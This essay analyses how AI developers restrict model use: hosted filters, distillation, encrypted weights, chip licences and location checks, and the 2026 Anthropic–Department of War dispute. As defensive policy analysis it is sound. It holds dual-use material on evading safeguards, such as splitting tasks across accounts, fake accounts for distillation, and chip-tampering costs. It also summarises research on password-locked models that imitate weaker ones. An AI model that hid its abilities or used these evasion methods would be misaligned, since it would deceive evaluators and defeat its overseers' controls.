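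A filter cannot distinguish a hired security tester from an attacker who sends the same request. The host can consider what it knows about the account, but it cannot observe what happens on the client's network. It must therefore either block honest testers or rely on the user's promise not to misuse the model.

A customer can also divide a task among several accounts so that no single account's record looks suspicious. The host can look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment card, but a careful customer will try not to leave any. Identity checks help because each extra account then needs another real person or convincing forgery. The customer could also use different companies' models for different parts of the task, so that no host has the whole record.

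A host can keep its promise to restrict a model only if its servers are secure enough to prevent theft of the weights. A thief could run the model without the filters, the logs or an account. Only the model's trained refusals would remain, and those are easy to remove. Because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, a single theft would also defeat the distinction between them.

Finally, the host controls the model but not the answers the model has already given. If the security firm's employee saves a working attack program, closing the account does not delete it. Someone who collects enough answers can also use them to train another model.

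### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on answers from a stronger one. It is not illegal in itself, and developers often use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. It becomes a way around a host's restrictions when a rival collects the hosted model's answers to train a model that the host does not control. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict this in their terms.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, recounts a small case that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because one expensive query could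 be used repeatedly. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

A filter for dangerous content would miss most requests that the host objects to only because of their purpose. Each one may be an ordinary problem in mathematics or programming that the host would answer for any other customer. The host therefore has to look for unusual numbers or patterns of requests.

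A simple calculation suggests when that will work. Suppose someone wants N answers, the host usually suspends an account after r of them, and each new account costs a. The accounts then cost about

C = aN / r,

in addition to the price of the answers. If r is 1,000 and a is $50, both invented figures, collecting 5,000 answers takes five accounts and costs $250. Collecting ten million takes 10,000 accounts and costs $500,000. A host has little chance of noticing the five accounts. It may well notice the 10,000, but a large AI company would happily spend $500,000 to catch up with a competitor. The host can raise the cost with stricter identity checks, which increase a, or faster detection, which reduces r.

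Anthropic says that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts. When it released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it blocked one publicly documented distillation technique, at first only for developer accounts opened on or after the release date. It delayed the change for existing accounts to avoid disrupting customers, which also gave distillers who already had accounts more time to use the technique.

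In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, AsiaOne reports. American officials had already raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, warning that some of this activity could amount to intellectual property theft. According to an American official familiar with the talks, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

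The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. The same official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, none gave figures, and people on each side have an obvious reason to prefer their own account. Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for powerful chips. These limits make the second view more plausible, but they don't show that distillation matters little.

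For a host that wants to prevent dangerous uses, the specific abilities a student model learns from its teacher matter more than the total effect on the gap. The student might learn only a few, and one of them could be dangerous. Anthropic warns that the student's developer can then publish the weights without adequate safeguards. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. They needed only those answers, whereas the researchers who built ChatBIT had needed Llama's weights.

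A contract adds little here, since the host would face obstacles in court similar to those Meta would have faced over ChatBIT. The host's best remedy is to suspend the accounts, but that only stops the distiller from collecting more answers.

### What customers give up

The host's control also creates risks for customers, most obviously the risk of losing access. A company that had built a product on Fable 5 in its first three days lost the model on the fourth, through no fault of its own. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a customer that could switch to one of them lost quality but not the whole service. Customers in the vetted programmes have less protection. OpenAI can suspend their special access without a refund if it thinks that is necessary for safety or for its business, and Anthropic can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.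 A security firm could lose its main tool in the middle of a job because of a misunderstanding.

The host also needs to see customers' data to detect misuse. Anthropic keeps requests to its Fable models, and the models' answers, for 30 days by default, which may be unacceptable to a bank or a hospital. Forrester said after the launch of Fable 5 that safety monitoring had come close to "potential government visibility", since a government may be able to demand whatever the host stores.

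Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it developed with more than 100 customers. Software still checks for misuse, but the data stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and by default the customer's staff do any human review. This should work well against a rogue employee at a bank, but less well against a dishonest customer, whose own staff would be reviewing the evidence. Anthropic was still rolling out the system in November, and in the meantime eligible customers could use Fable 5.2 with no data retention. To protect those customers' privacy, Anthropic gave up much of its ability to detect past misuse.

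A customer that cannot accept these terms can run an open-weight model on its own computers. That model would probably be less capable, but no developer could read the customer's requests or switch the model off, whatever the customer used it for.

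## Cryptographic and hardware locks

Suppose a hospital wants to use an advanced model but isn't allowed to send patients' records to an outside server, while the developer doesn't want to hand over weights that anyone could copy. An arrangement like a PAL could satisfy both. The hospital would have the machine, but it would run the model only after someone elsewhere released a key.

Companies already sell systems that lock the weights in this way. The chip could also be locked so that it stops working without a licence, but such chips exist only as designs. Chip makers have so far gone no further than checking where their products are. Models whose abilities depend on a secret key are still mostly a subject for research and theory.

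| Design | What goes in | What the system checks | What comes out | What the restriction relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | The encrypted model and a user's request | That a genuine chip is running approved software | An answer, but not the weights | The chip maker, the approved software and whoever releases the key |
| Licensed chip | A signed licence | That the licence is genuine and new | Any computation, until the licence runs out | The licence issuer, the chip's designers and the factory |
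| Location check | A question from a server at a known place | How soon the chip's signed reply arrives | A maximum distance from the server | The server and the secrecy of the chip's signing key |
| Key-dependent model | A request and a secret key | Whether the key is right | A full answer, or a poor one without the key | The secrecy of the key, and the training or mathematics behind the lock |

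### Weights that stay encrypted

Ordinary encryption protects a model's weights on a disk, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. An administrator can then usually read them from memory. Some processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the operating system cannot read. The weights are decrypted only inside that area.

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* explains how a developer can deliver a model this way. In the hospital's case, the developer sends encrypted weights and a package of approved software, which the hospital starts on suitable hardware. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed report of what it is running. If the report passes the checks, a key-release service sends the decryption key into the protected area. Doctors can then send requests and receive answers, but the hospital's administrators cannot read the weights.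 According to NVIDIA, the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights, while the hospital decides which data go in and where the answers go.

Encryption prevents copying and retraining, but it doesn't stop a doctor from making a forbidden request. Attestation can help if the approved software includes a filter. If the hospital removes the filter, the attestation report changes and the hospital doesn't receive the decryption key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this "controlled deployment". The method lets a developer apply a host's filters on a machine the developer doesn't own, without reading the customer's requests.

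That privacy weakens the filter, because a dishonest customer with a private copy could spend months on trial and error without losing an account. In Anthropic's test of its filter system, participants found only one high-risk method of getting past it in about 1,700 hours of combined effort, and a host would probably notice that many forbidden requests. The developer could make the software delete its key after a certain number of blocked requests, much as modern PALs disable a weapon after too many wrong codes. But then one careless employee, or a run of false alarms, could leave a hospital without its model.

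Commercial products already use this technology. Model Vault Encrypted, from the Canadian AI company Cohere, runs models inside a protected area. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, it is meant to prevent both Cohere and the owner of the servers from reading a customer's requests or the answers. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* states that an attestation service run by Intel checks the system, and that the protection has to cover the AI chips as well as the main processor, because requests and weights pass through both. The product mainly protects customers from the company that runs the model, but the same hardware can also protect a developer from its customer, which is what the hospital's developer needs.

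Anthropic has published a design study, the *Confidential Inference Paper*, with Irregular, an AI security company. The paper distinguishes the owner of the model, the owner of the data and the provider of the computers, which may be a cloud company or the customer's own data centre. According to Irregular, attestation lets these parties confirm that the software will not copy or leak their secrets. The study is a sign that a leading developer takes the approach seriously, but it is not evidence that its models already run this way.

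The protection has serious limits when the customer is the adversary. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers an administrator who tries to read the memory, an attacker who copies weights from a disk and someone who uses ordinary debugging tools. It does not cover physical attacks, side channels (clues such as timing or power use), flaws in the approved software or a dishonest person at the key-release service. Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken the guarantees of current protected chips. The lock should therefore stop a curious administrator at the hospital, but a developer should not rely on it against a state laboratory that has the machines on its own premises.

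### Chips that stop without a licence

Encryption protects only the weights of the developer who uses it, whereas a lock on the chip would apply to anything that ran on that chip, including a stolen or open-weight model.

Much of the current work on such locks goes back to two publications from January 2024. In one, *Secure, Governable Chips*, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that many chips already had much of the necessary security technology and that governments could use it without secret monitoring or back doors. In the other, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed two mechanisms for exported chips. The first would limit which chips can work together, so that a buyer could not combine small orders into a supercomputer. The second, offline licensing, would let a chip run for a limited time or amount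 of work before its owner needed a new licence, much like a prepaid electricity meter.

Some of the parts needed for hardware locks already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), drawing on RAND's analysis, notes that NVIDIA's H100 chip already counts its operations, memory accesses and power use, so a designer could add limits set by a licence.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design for a licence system. A small circuit on the chip, called a security block, generates a random number. The owner sends this number to the licence issuer, which signs it with a secret key and returns the result as a licence. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its stored allowance. Every operation uses some of this allowance, and when it runs out, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work.

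To disable a chip, the issuer only has to stop sending licences. This works even if the chip is in a shielded room with no internet connection, where an "off" signal might never reach it. The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence, because the chance of the same number coming up twice is less than one in a trillion trillion. As with a PAL, the vital secret is stored elsewhere. The chip holds only the public half of the key, which can check a signature but not create one.

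With only one security block, a possessor would have a single target. Petrie therefore proposes thousands, each in control of something small but essential, such as directing data from one part of the chip to another. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100, which has 80 billion. The possessor would have to get past most or all of them without damaging the chip. If each alteration succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of success with n blocks is

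s = qⁿ.

For example, a laboratory skilled enough to have a q of 99.9 per cent would have a 37 per cent chance of unlocking a chip with 1,000 blocks, but only about a 0.005 per cent chance with 10,000 blocks.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the blocks are independent. A mistake in the design might affect every block, and anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could license any number of chips. Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block and using different keys for different batches of chips. Some kinds of block are weaker than others. Petrie estimates that a version without cryptography could withstand about a year of guessing after five years in use.

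The design's main aim is fairly modest. It is meant to stop a secret project with a $1 billion budget from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. For 10,000 chips, that budget comes to $100,000 each, probably more than a chip costs, so a smuggler would do better to look for unlocked ones. Petrie considers it a more ambitious goal to resist a state that has the chips and attacks them openly.

A licence of this kind cannot distinguish a cancer study from a weapons programme. Petrie and colleagues propose a more flexible system, in which a second processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can inspect all data passing between them. It could report how much computing power went into training a model, block training runs above a limit, or let a model run only with its safeguards in place. Both processors would sit in a sealed enclosure. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the system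 would wipe its secret keys and could destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that this self-destruction is necessary if the device guarantees how its owner will use the chip in future, because the device has to disable the chip before anyone can get around the rules. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that even then, the device would have no information about what happens to the results. It could not distinguish a user who searches for software flaws to repair them from one who plans to exploit them, and hosts have the same problem.

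None of this is close to wide use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that reviewers rated such on-chip mechanisms at low readiness, with no working prototypes. New designs take years to reach the market, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that engineers can add these mechanisms to existing chips only if the chips already have suitable firmware, the basic software that controls them. Chips sold without a lock will therefore remain in use for years after the first locked ones appear.

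Chip makers also have commercial reasons to move slowly on security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that when the same chip runs and checks the work, improving its security may delay or change the whole product. The paper suggests using separate checking devices instead. A manufacturer could improve these without redesigning its main product, but whoever has the chip might find them easier to disconnect.

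### Checking where a chip is

A location check is easier to build than a licence system because it doesn't have to stop the chip. A server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable question, and the chip signs and returns a reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the signal has made a round trip, so the chip's distance d in kilometres satisfies

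d ≤ 150t.

A reply within 2 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer unless someone has extracted the chip's signing key and put it in another device.

Signals in real networks travel more slowly and less directly than a beam of light. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the research centre CSET that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not to establish who is using a chip or which building it is in.

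A check like this is an alarm, so it raises p, the chance that someone detects a breach, but not C, the cost of getting past a lock. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate it highly effective but not impossible to evade. It also reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. They recommend running it continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

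Inspections also have weaknesses. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers after the real ones were gone. Dummy servers would fail a location check because they cannot sign a reply to it.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses server data and communication delays. NVIDIA did not say when the requirement would begin.

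### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is now close to requiring checks of this kind, but not an off-switch. In 2025 Bill Foster, a member of Congress who had once designed chips, was planning a bill that, according to Reuters, would track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. In a talk that May, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) also proposed time-limited licences.

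The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, has a narrower aim. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft accepts inspections of data centres, statements by companies or electronic location checks. A July 2025 version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would also let an American company certify that it kept secure and continuous control of its chips. Some owners could therefore comply by making a promise, without any new technology.

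PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarizes the Senate version of the bill, which would require location verification within 180 days and a one-year study of ways to prevent tampering and check what chips are computing. The Commerce Department could then require additional mechanisms within two years. The final text may differ.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July its supporters expected to attach it to the Senate's annual defence bill (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to its inclusion in the final package (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The measure is not yet law, but its prospects are good because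 Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told *MIT Technology Review* in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could do the tracking. NVIDIA never put this in writing and did not respond to the magazine. Less than three weeks later, it announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, which is better evidence that at least a software version is practical.

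China objects to such controls and suspects that they may already exist. In summer 2025 its internet regulator questioned NVIDIA about the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in the company's chips (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). NVIDIA replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches. A year later, the Chinese government criticised the plan to put the Chip Security Act and two other bills into the defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

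No one has publicly proved that the H20 contains a hidden switch, but China's concern is as understandable as Pakistan's fear of an American nuclear lock. A buyer cannot easily inspect billions of transistors, and some American politicians have proposed the features that the regulator described. A location check might reassure the United States but still drive Chinese customers towards Chinese chips.

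### Models that need a secret key

A developer could also try to put the lock in the model itself. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained language models to perform well when a request contained a password and to imitate a weaker model when it did not. They wanted to know whether testers could uncover hidden abilities, so their experiment also tested the strength of the lock. Further training on a few good examples was often enough to recover the full abilities without the password, because the knowledge was still in the weights, as it is in a model trained to refuse.

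A stronger design would need the key for the calculation itself, because someone who can edit a program that only checks the key can remove the check. Cryptographers study a possible solution called obfuscation, which turns a program into one that does the same job but is impossible to understand. A developer who could obfuscate a model together with its filter could publish both, and nobody would be able to separate them.

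The most demanding definition, virtual black-box obfuscation, requires that anything a person can efficiently learn from the disguised program, they could also learn by just running the original and looking at its outputs. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program. They constructed programs that reveal a secret to anyone who has working code for them, however well disguised, but not to someone who can only run them. Their proof leaves open whether particular programs can be protected this way.

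A weaker kind is possible under assumptions that cryptographers consider plausible. Indistinguishability obfuscation takes two programs of the same size that always give the same answers, and disguises them so that nobody can efficiently tell which was which. If O is the method of disguise and P₁ and P₂ are the two programs, then

O(P₁) ≈ O(P₂),

where ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2020 how to build this from well-studied mathematical problems. It hides a program's workings as well as any method could for a program of that size. However, this doesn't guarantee that a filter would be inseparable from a particular model, because an equally good disguise might not exist.

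Disguising a language model this way would take far too much computation to be practical. Early prototypes took hours to disguise programs that did little more than compare a short number with a secret one, while a language model performs billions of calculations for each word. Even the much easier task of proving that an answer came from a particular model, without revealing the weights, is slow. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* finds that zero-knowledge proofs, which can do this, slow a model down by several orders of magnitude. At a thousandfold slowdown, an answer that now takes ten seconds would take almost three hours. Protected chips are much faster, which is why companies use them despite their weaker guarantees.

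Even perfect obfuscation, which would stop anyone from removing the model's filter, would leave some problems unsolved. Someone who had the disguised program could copy the whole thing, share the key with friends, try any number of requests, and collect the answers to train another model. Unlike with a hosted model, there would be no provider to notice an attack or close an account.

The filter itself could not be perfect either. In 2025 Sarah Ball, Greg Gluch, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that there are language models for which no efficient filter on requests can work. Someone can disguise a harmful request so that the model understands it but a filter with less computing power than the model cannot distinguish it from a harmless one. They proved a similar result for filters on answers in some settings, and concluded that a filter outside the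 model cannot guarantee safety.

The theorem shows what can happen in the worst case, so it doesn't predict how often a given filter will fail. Filters outside the model can still stop most people and make attacks difficult. The theorem also has little bearing on methods that use the model's internal activity, as the probe in Anthropic's newer system does. A designer who wants a guarantee would need to build judgement into the model or give the filter computing power comparable to the model's.

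### Unlimited time with the hardware

Someone who has a locked chip can study it for as long as they like. Guards watch nuclear weapons, and soldiers would search for a stolen one, but a private laboratory might tamper with a chip without anyone noticing. The laboratory can also buy spares, so it can keep trying to unlock the chips even if each failed attempt destroys one.

How much this matters depends on what the lock protects. Let R be the cost of learning to break it, including the ruined chips, and u the cost of then unlocking each further chip. Unlocking N chips costs

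C = R + uN.

As an invented example, suppose the one-time cost R is $50 million and a smuggler has 10,000 chips. If the per-chip cost u is $500, the total is $55 million, or $5,500 per chip, which a wealthy buyer might pay. Raising u to $100,000 brings the total to $1.05 billion, or $105,000 per chip. Petrie's thousands of security blocks are meant to keep u high, so that success with one chip doesn't help much with the next.

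Someone who wants a model's weights needs to break only one machine. They can then copy the weights for almost nothing and run them on ordinary chips, so N is 1 and a high u hardly helps. Protected hardware is therefore better suited to controlling a large supply of chips than to keeping a valuable model secret from the people who hold the hardware.

Even a temporary lock on a model's weights can be useful if other developers will soon match the model's abilities. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched the cyberattack abilities of Claude Mythos Preview within about five months, so a one-year lock on Mythos would have lasted longer than the advantage it protected. If a dangerous ability stayed rare for longer, a year might not be enough.

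Physical security can make up for some of the weakness of cryptographic and hardware locks. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions of their system to rely on ordinary locks, seals, sensors and cameras. At a bank's data centre, these might give the developer time to withhold the next key or send an inspector, but only if the people watching the cameras don't answer to the bank.

### Arguments for and against the locks

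Petrie and colleagues see hardware locks as a way to restrict AI use by terrorists who may not care about punishment and states that may be powerful enough to resist it. Locks also let governments respond to unexpected danger. For example, if a developer discovered that a common training method produced uncontrollable systems, a licence issuer could stop large training runs without first finding every data centre.

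Supporters also think locks could allow more people to use AI. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks would let the United States approve more chip sales, and that without them it must choose between restricting exports broadly and accepting smuggling. Controlled deployment can similarly let a hospital use a model in a country where the developer would never leave unprotected weights. These benefits are a good argument for a lock that only discourages theft, as long as officials don't assume it would stop a hostile state.

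The main security objection is that a switch able to stop a million chips is a very attractive target. Someone who stole the signing key could unlock all the chips, and someone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable them. NVIDIA made a similar argument in 2025, warning that hackers could exploit any kill switch. Petrie proposes storing backups of the key in different places and requiring several organisations to act together to use it. These precautions reduce the risk from a single theft but make it harder to issue licences quickly.

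Power cuts create another difficulty. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken internet connection doesn't stop an honest customer's work. In this design, however, every chip's allowance falls to zero when it loses power. This prevents a thief who unplugs a chip from using the rest of its licence, but it also means that a hospital needs new licences to use its model again after a power cut, when its internet connection may be down too.

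The strength of the privacy objection depends on the design. The CAIS Action Fund says that location checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. That is plausible for a signal accurate to 20 miles, which reveals nothing about the work a chip is doing. It is less clearly true of a processor that inspects everything the chip does. Petrie and colleagues would limit what leaves the device to simple statements, such as that a training run stayed below a certain size, and they want the design to be open to public inspection. Customers would still have to trust that the factory followed the published design. Even a simple licence request would send about 10 kilobytes out of a data centre, which may be unacceptable to an operator that has cut all outside connections.

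The danger of concentrated power is harder to address with engineering. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models for foreign nationals in June 2026, customers could switch to other models. By withholding chip licences, a government could block those too, including open-weight models on customers' own machines. It could do this to a rival country, a disobedient company or a political opponent. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". They suggest that several major states should have to approve any rule, or that the devices should only verify what happens, not block anything.

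Shared control would restrain each state, but it could also leave them unable to act. If five governments each had a veto, a government that benefited from a dangerous project could prevent the others from stopping it. A majority vote would avoid this, but a state that expected to be outvoted might refuse to join.

States that can make their own chips could also leave. Petrie and colleagues use a simple model to estimate when they would stay. An agreement is stable if quick detection keeps a cheating state's chance of winning an AI race at or below 75 per cent, the race carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and victory is worth no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. If defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, cheating is worth

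0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01,

compared with 1 for keeping the agreement, so these figures are roughly the break-even point. All of them are guesses, and a government that put the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent would have a reason to leave. A country without chip factories would have no such choice unless another country was willing to sell it unlocked chips.

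## The 2026 dispute over military use of Claude and ChatGPT

In early 2026, the US Department of War told Anthropic to drop its bans on the military using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic refused, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reached an agreement with the department on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Anthropic's bans were promises with no technical lock to enforce them. OpenAI also relies on promises, but it runs filters on the system as well, which it says make its limits easier to enforce.

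In its 2026 ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, said that lethal autonomous warfare could involve a model identifying a military target, deciding that it meets the conditions for an attack and launching the strike, with no person taking part.

### A promise with no lock behind it

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the department began using Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always included the two bans.

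The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that these bans were purely contractual, since Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts or control a model it has delivered. Anthropic also cannot send out a small update, as most software companies do, because changing Claude means training a new model to replace the old one. Cloud providers and the department test each new model before anyone uses it in operations.

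Anthropic shapes the model before delivery. The D.C. Circuit notes that the company has blocked Claude from tasks such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and trains it to follow a "constitution", a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. A model trained this way might refuse some requests from a soldier. But the district court found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two bans.

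The department had no lock to get past, and Anthropic would probably never have learned of a breach, especially a classified one, so the left side of the deterrence condition, C + pL > B, was close to zero. The department also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. One likely reason both sides still fought so hard over the bans is that promises restrain large organisations from within. The department's lawyers and contractors read its contracts, and an officer who wanted to ignore a ban would need their help. The two sides also disagreed about whether a supplier should have any say in how the military uses its product.

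### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two bans.

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy in a memorandum on AI strategy, which included the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract the department uses to buy AI services, and called for models free of usage constraints that might limit lawful military applications.

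An "any lawful use" clause leaves the law as the only limit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael that the law was not enough to limit surveillance, because AI makes things possible that existing law does not address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy records about a million people but lack the staff to read them, while a model could read them all. Amodei also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He objected to autonomous weapons because Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough yet, and a mistake could be grave. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

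Michael has described another disagreement, over exceptions to the bans. He says Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of them. This resembles a PAL, because someone far away would have to approve each use separately. It also raises General Lemnitzer's objection that the message might not get through during a war. Michael had a further reason to object, because the approval would come from a private company rather than the president. But Claude Gov had no lock, so a unit that could not reach Anthropic could still have used the model, with any legal dispute settled afterwards.

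### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and the department's partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies essential to national security, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. This second threat treated Claude as essential, even though the first treated it as too dangerous to use.

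In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei refused to give the department the access it wanted. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide that access.

The following afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Both men gave the department up to six months to replace Claude.

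On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model might contain hidden biases or back doors, and that the company had demanded a role in approving operations. He also complained that Anthropic had become hostile in the press and had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

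This last complaint concerned a comment an Anthropic executive made to a contractor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report that quotes the appeals court at length, the case file includes press accounts linking the comment to the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designations, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to this use of Claude.

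Michael was still negotiating after the designations. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

Agencies from the Treasury to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission blocked or cancelled Claude, and more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Contract law normally makes the party that breaks a promise pay for it, but Anthropic faced this loss for refusing to release the department from a promise that neither side had accused it of breaking.

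### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the department may use OpenAI's models in classified settings "for all lawful purposes". But OpenAI also says it has three "red lines": the models may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system.

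OpenAI relies on more than the contract to keep the department within these lines. It provides the models only through the cloud and never installs them on "edge" devices, such as drones and other equipment in the field. It runs its own safety stack of training, filters and monitoring, and says it keeps full discretion over that stack. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the government, and cleared safety researchers stay involved.

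| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What the contract allows | Many national security uses, but not the two that Anthropic bans | All lawful purposes, within the published limits |
| What monitors the model in use | A tool that records risk scores but cannot intervene | Filters that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Whether the developer can see misuse | No | Partly, through its filters and cleared staff |
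| What the developer can do about a breach | Withhold the next model or go to court | Block requests, end the contract or go to court |

OpenAI's advantage comes from running the filters itself. Cloud deployment alone does not give a developer this control, since cloud providers also deliver Claude Gov.

The published clauses are narrower than the red lines. The department may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or its own policy requires human control. It also may not use the system for other high-stakes decisions that those rules require a person to approve. Intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, and with several named laws and directives. The agreement also rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with those laws and directives.

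On 2 March, OpenAI announced two additions. The first states that the department shall not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second explains that this covers deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with commercially bought personal data. Including bought data matters because agencies have been able to buy information, such as phone locations, that they might need a warrant to demand from a phone company. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

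### Are OpenAI's limits more enforceable?

OpenAI claims that its arrangement protects its red lines better than Anthropic's original contract did. It is probably right about detecting breaches. In a hypothetical month, the department sends a million requests, 100 of which break the limits. If OpenAI's filters flag 90 per cent of those and 0.1 per cent of the rest, its cleared staff would have about 1,090 requests to review, including 90 real breaches. Even with much worse filters, OpenAI would learn more about how its models are used than Anthropic could learn about the use of Claude Gov.

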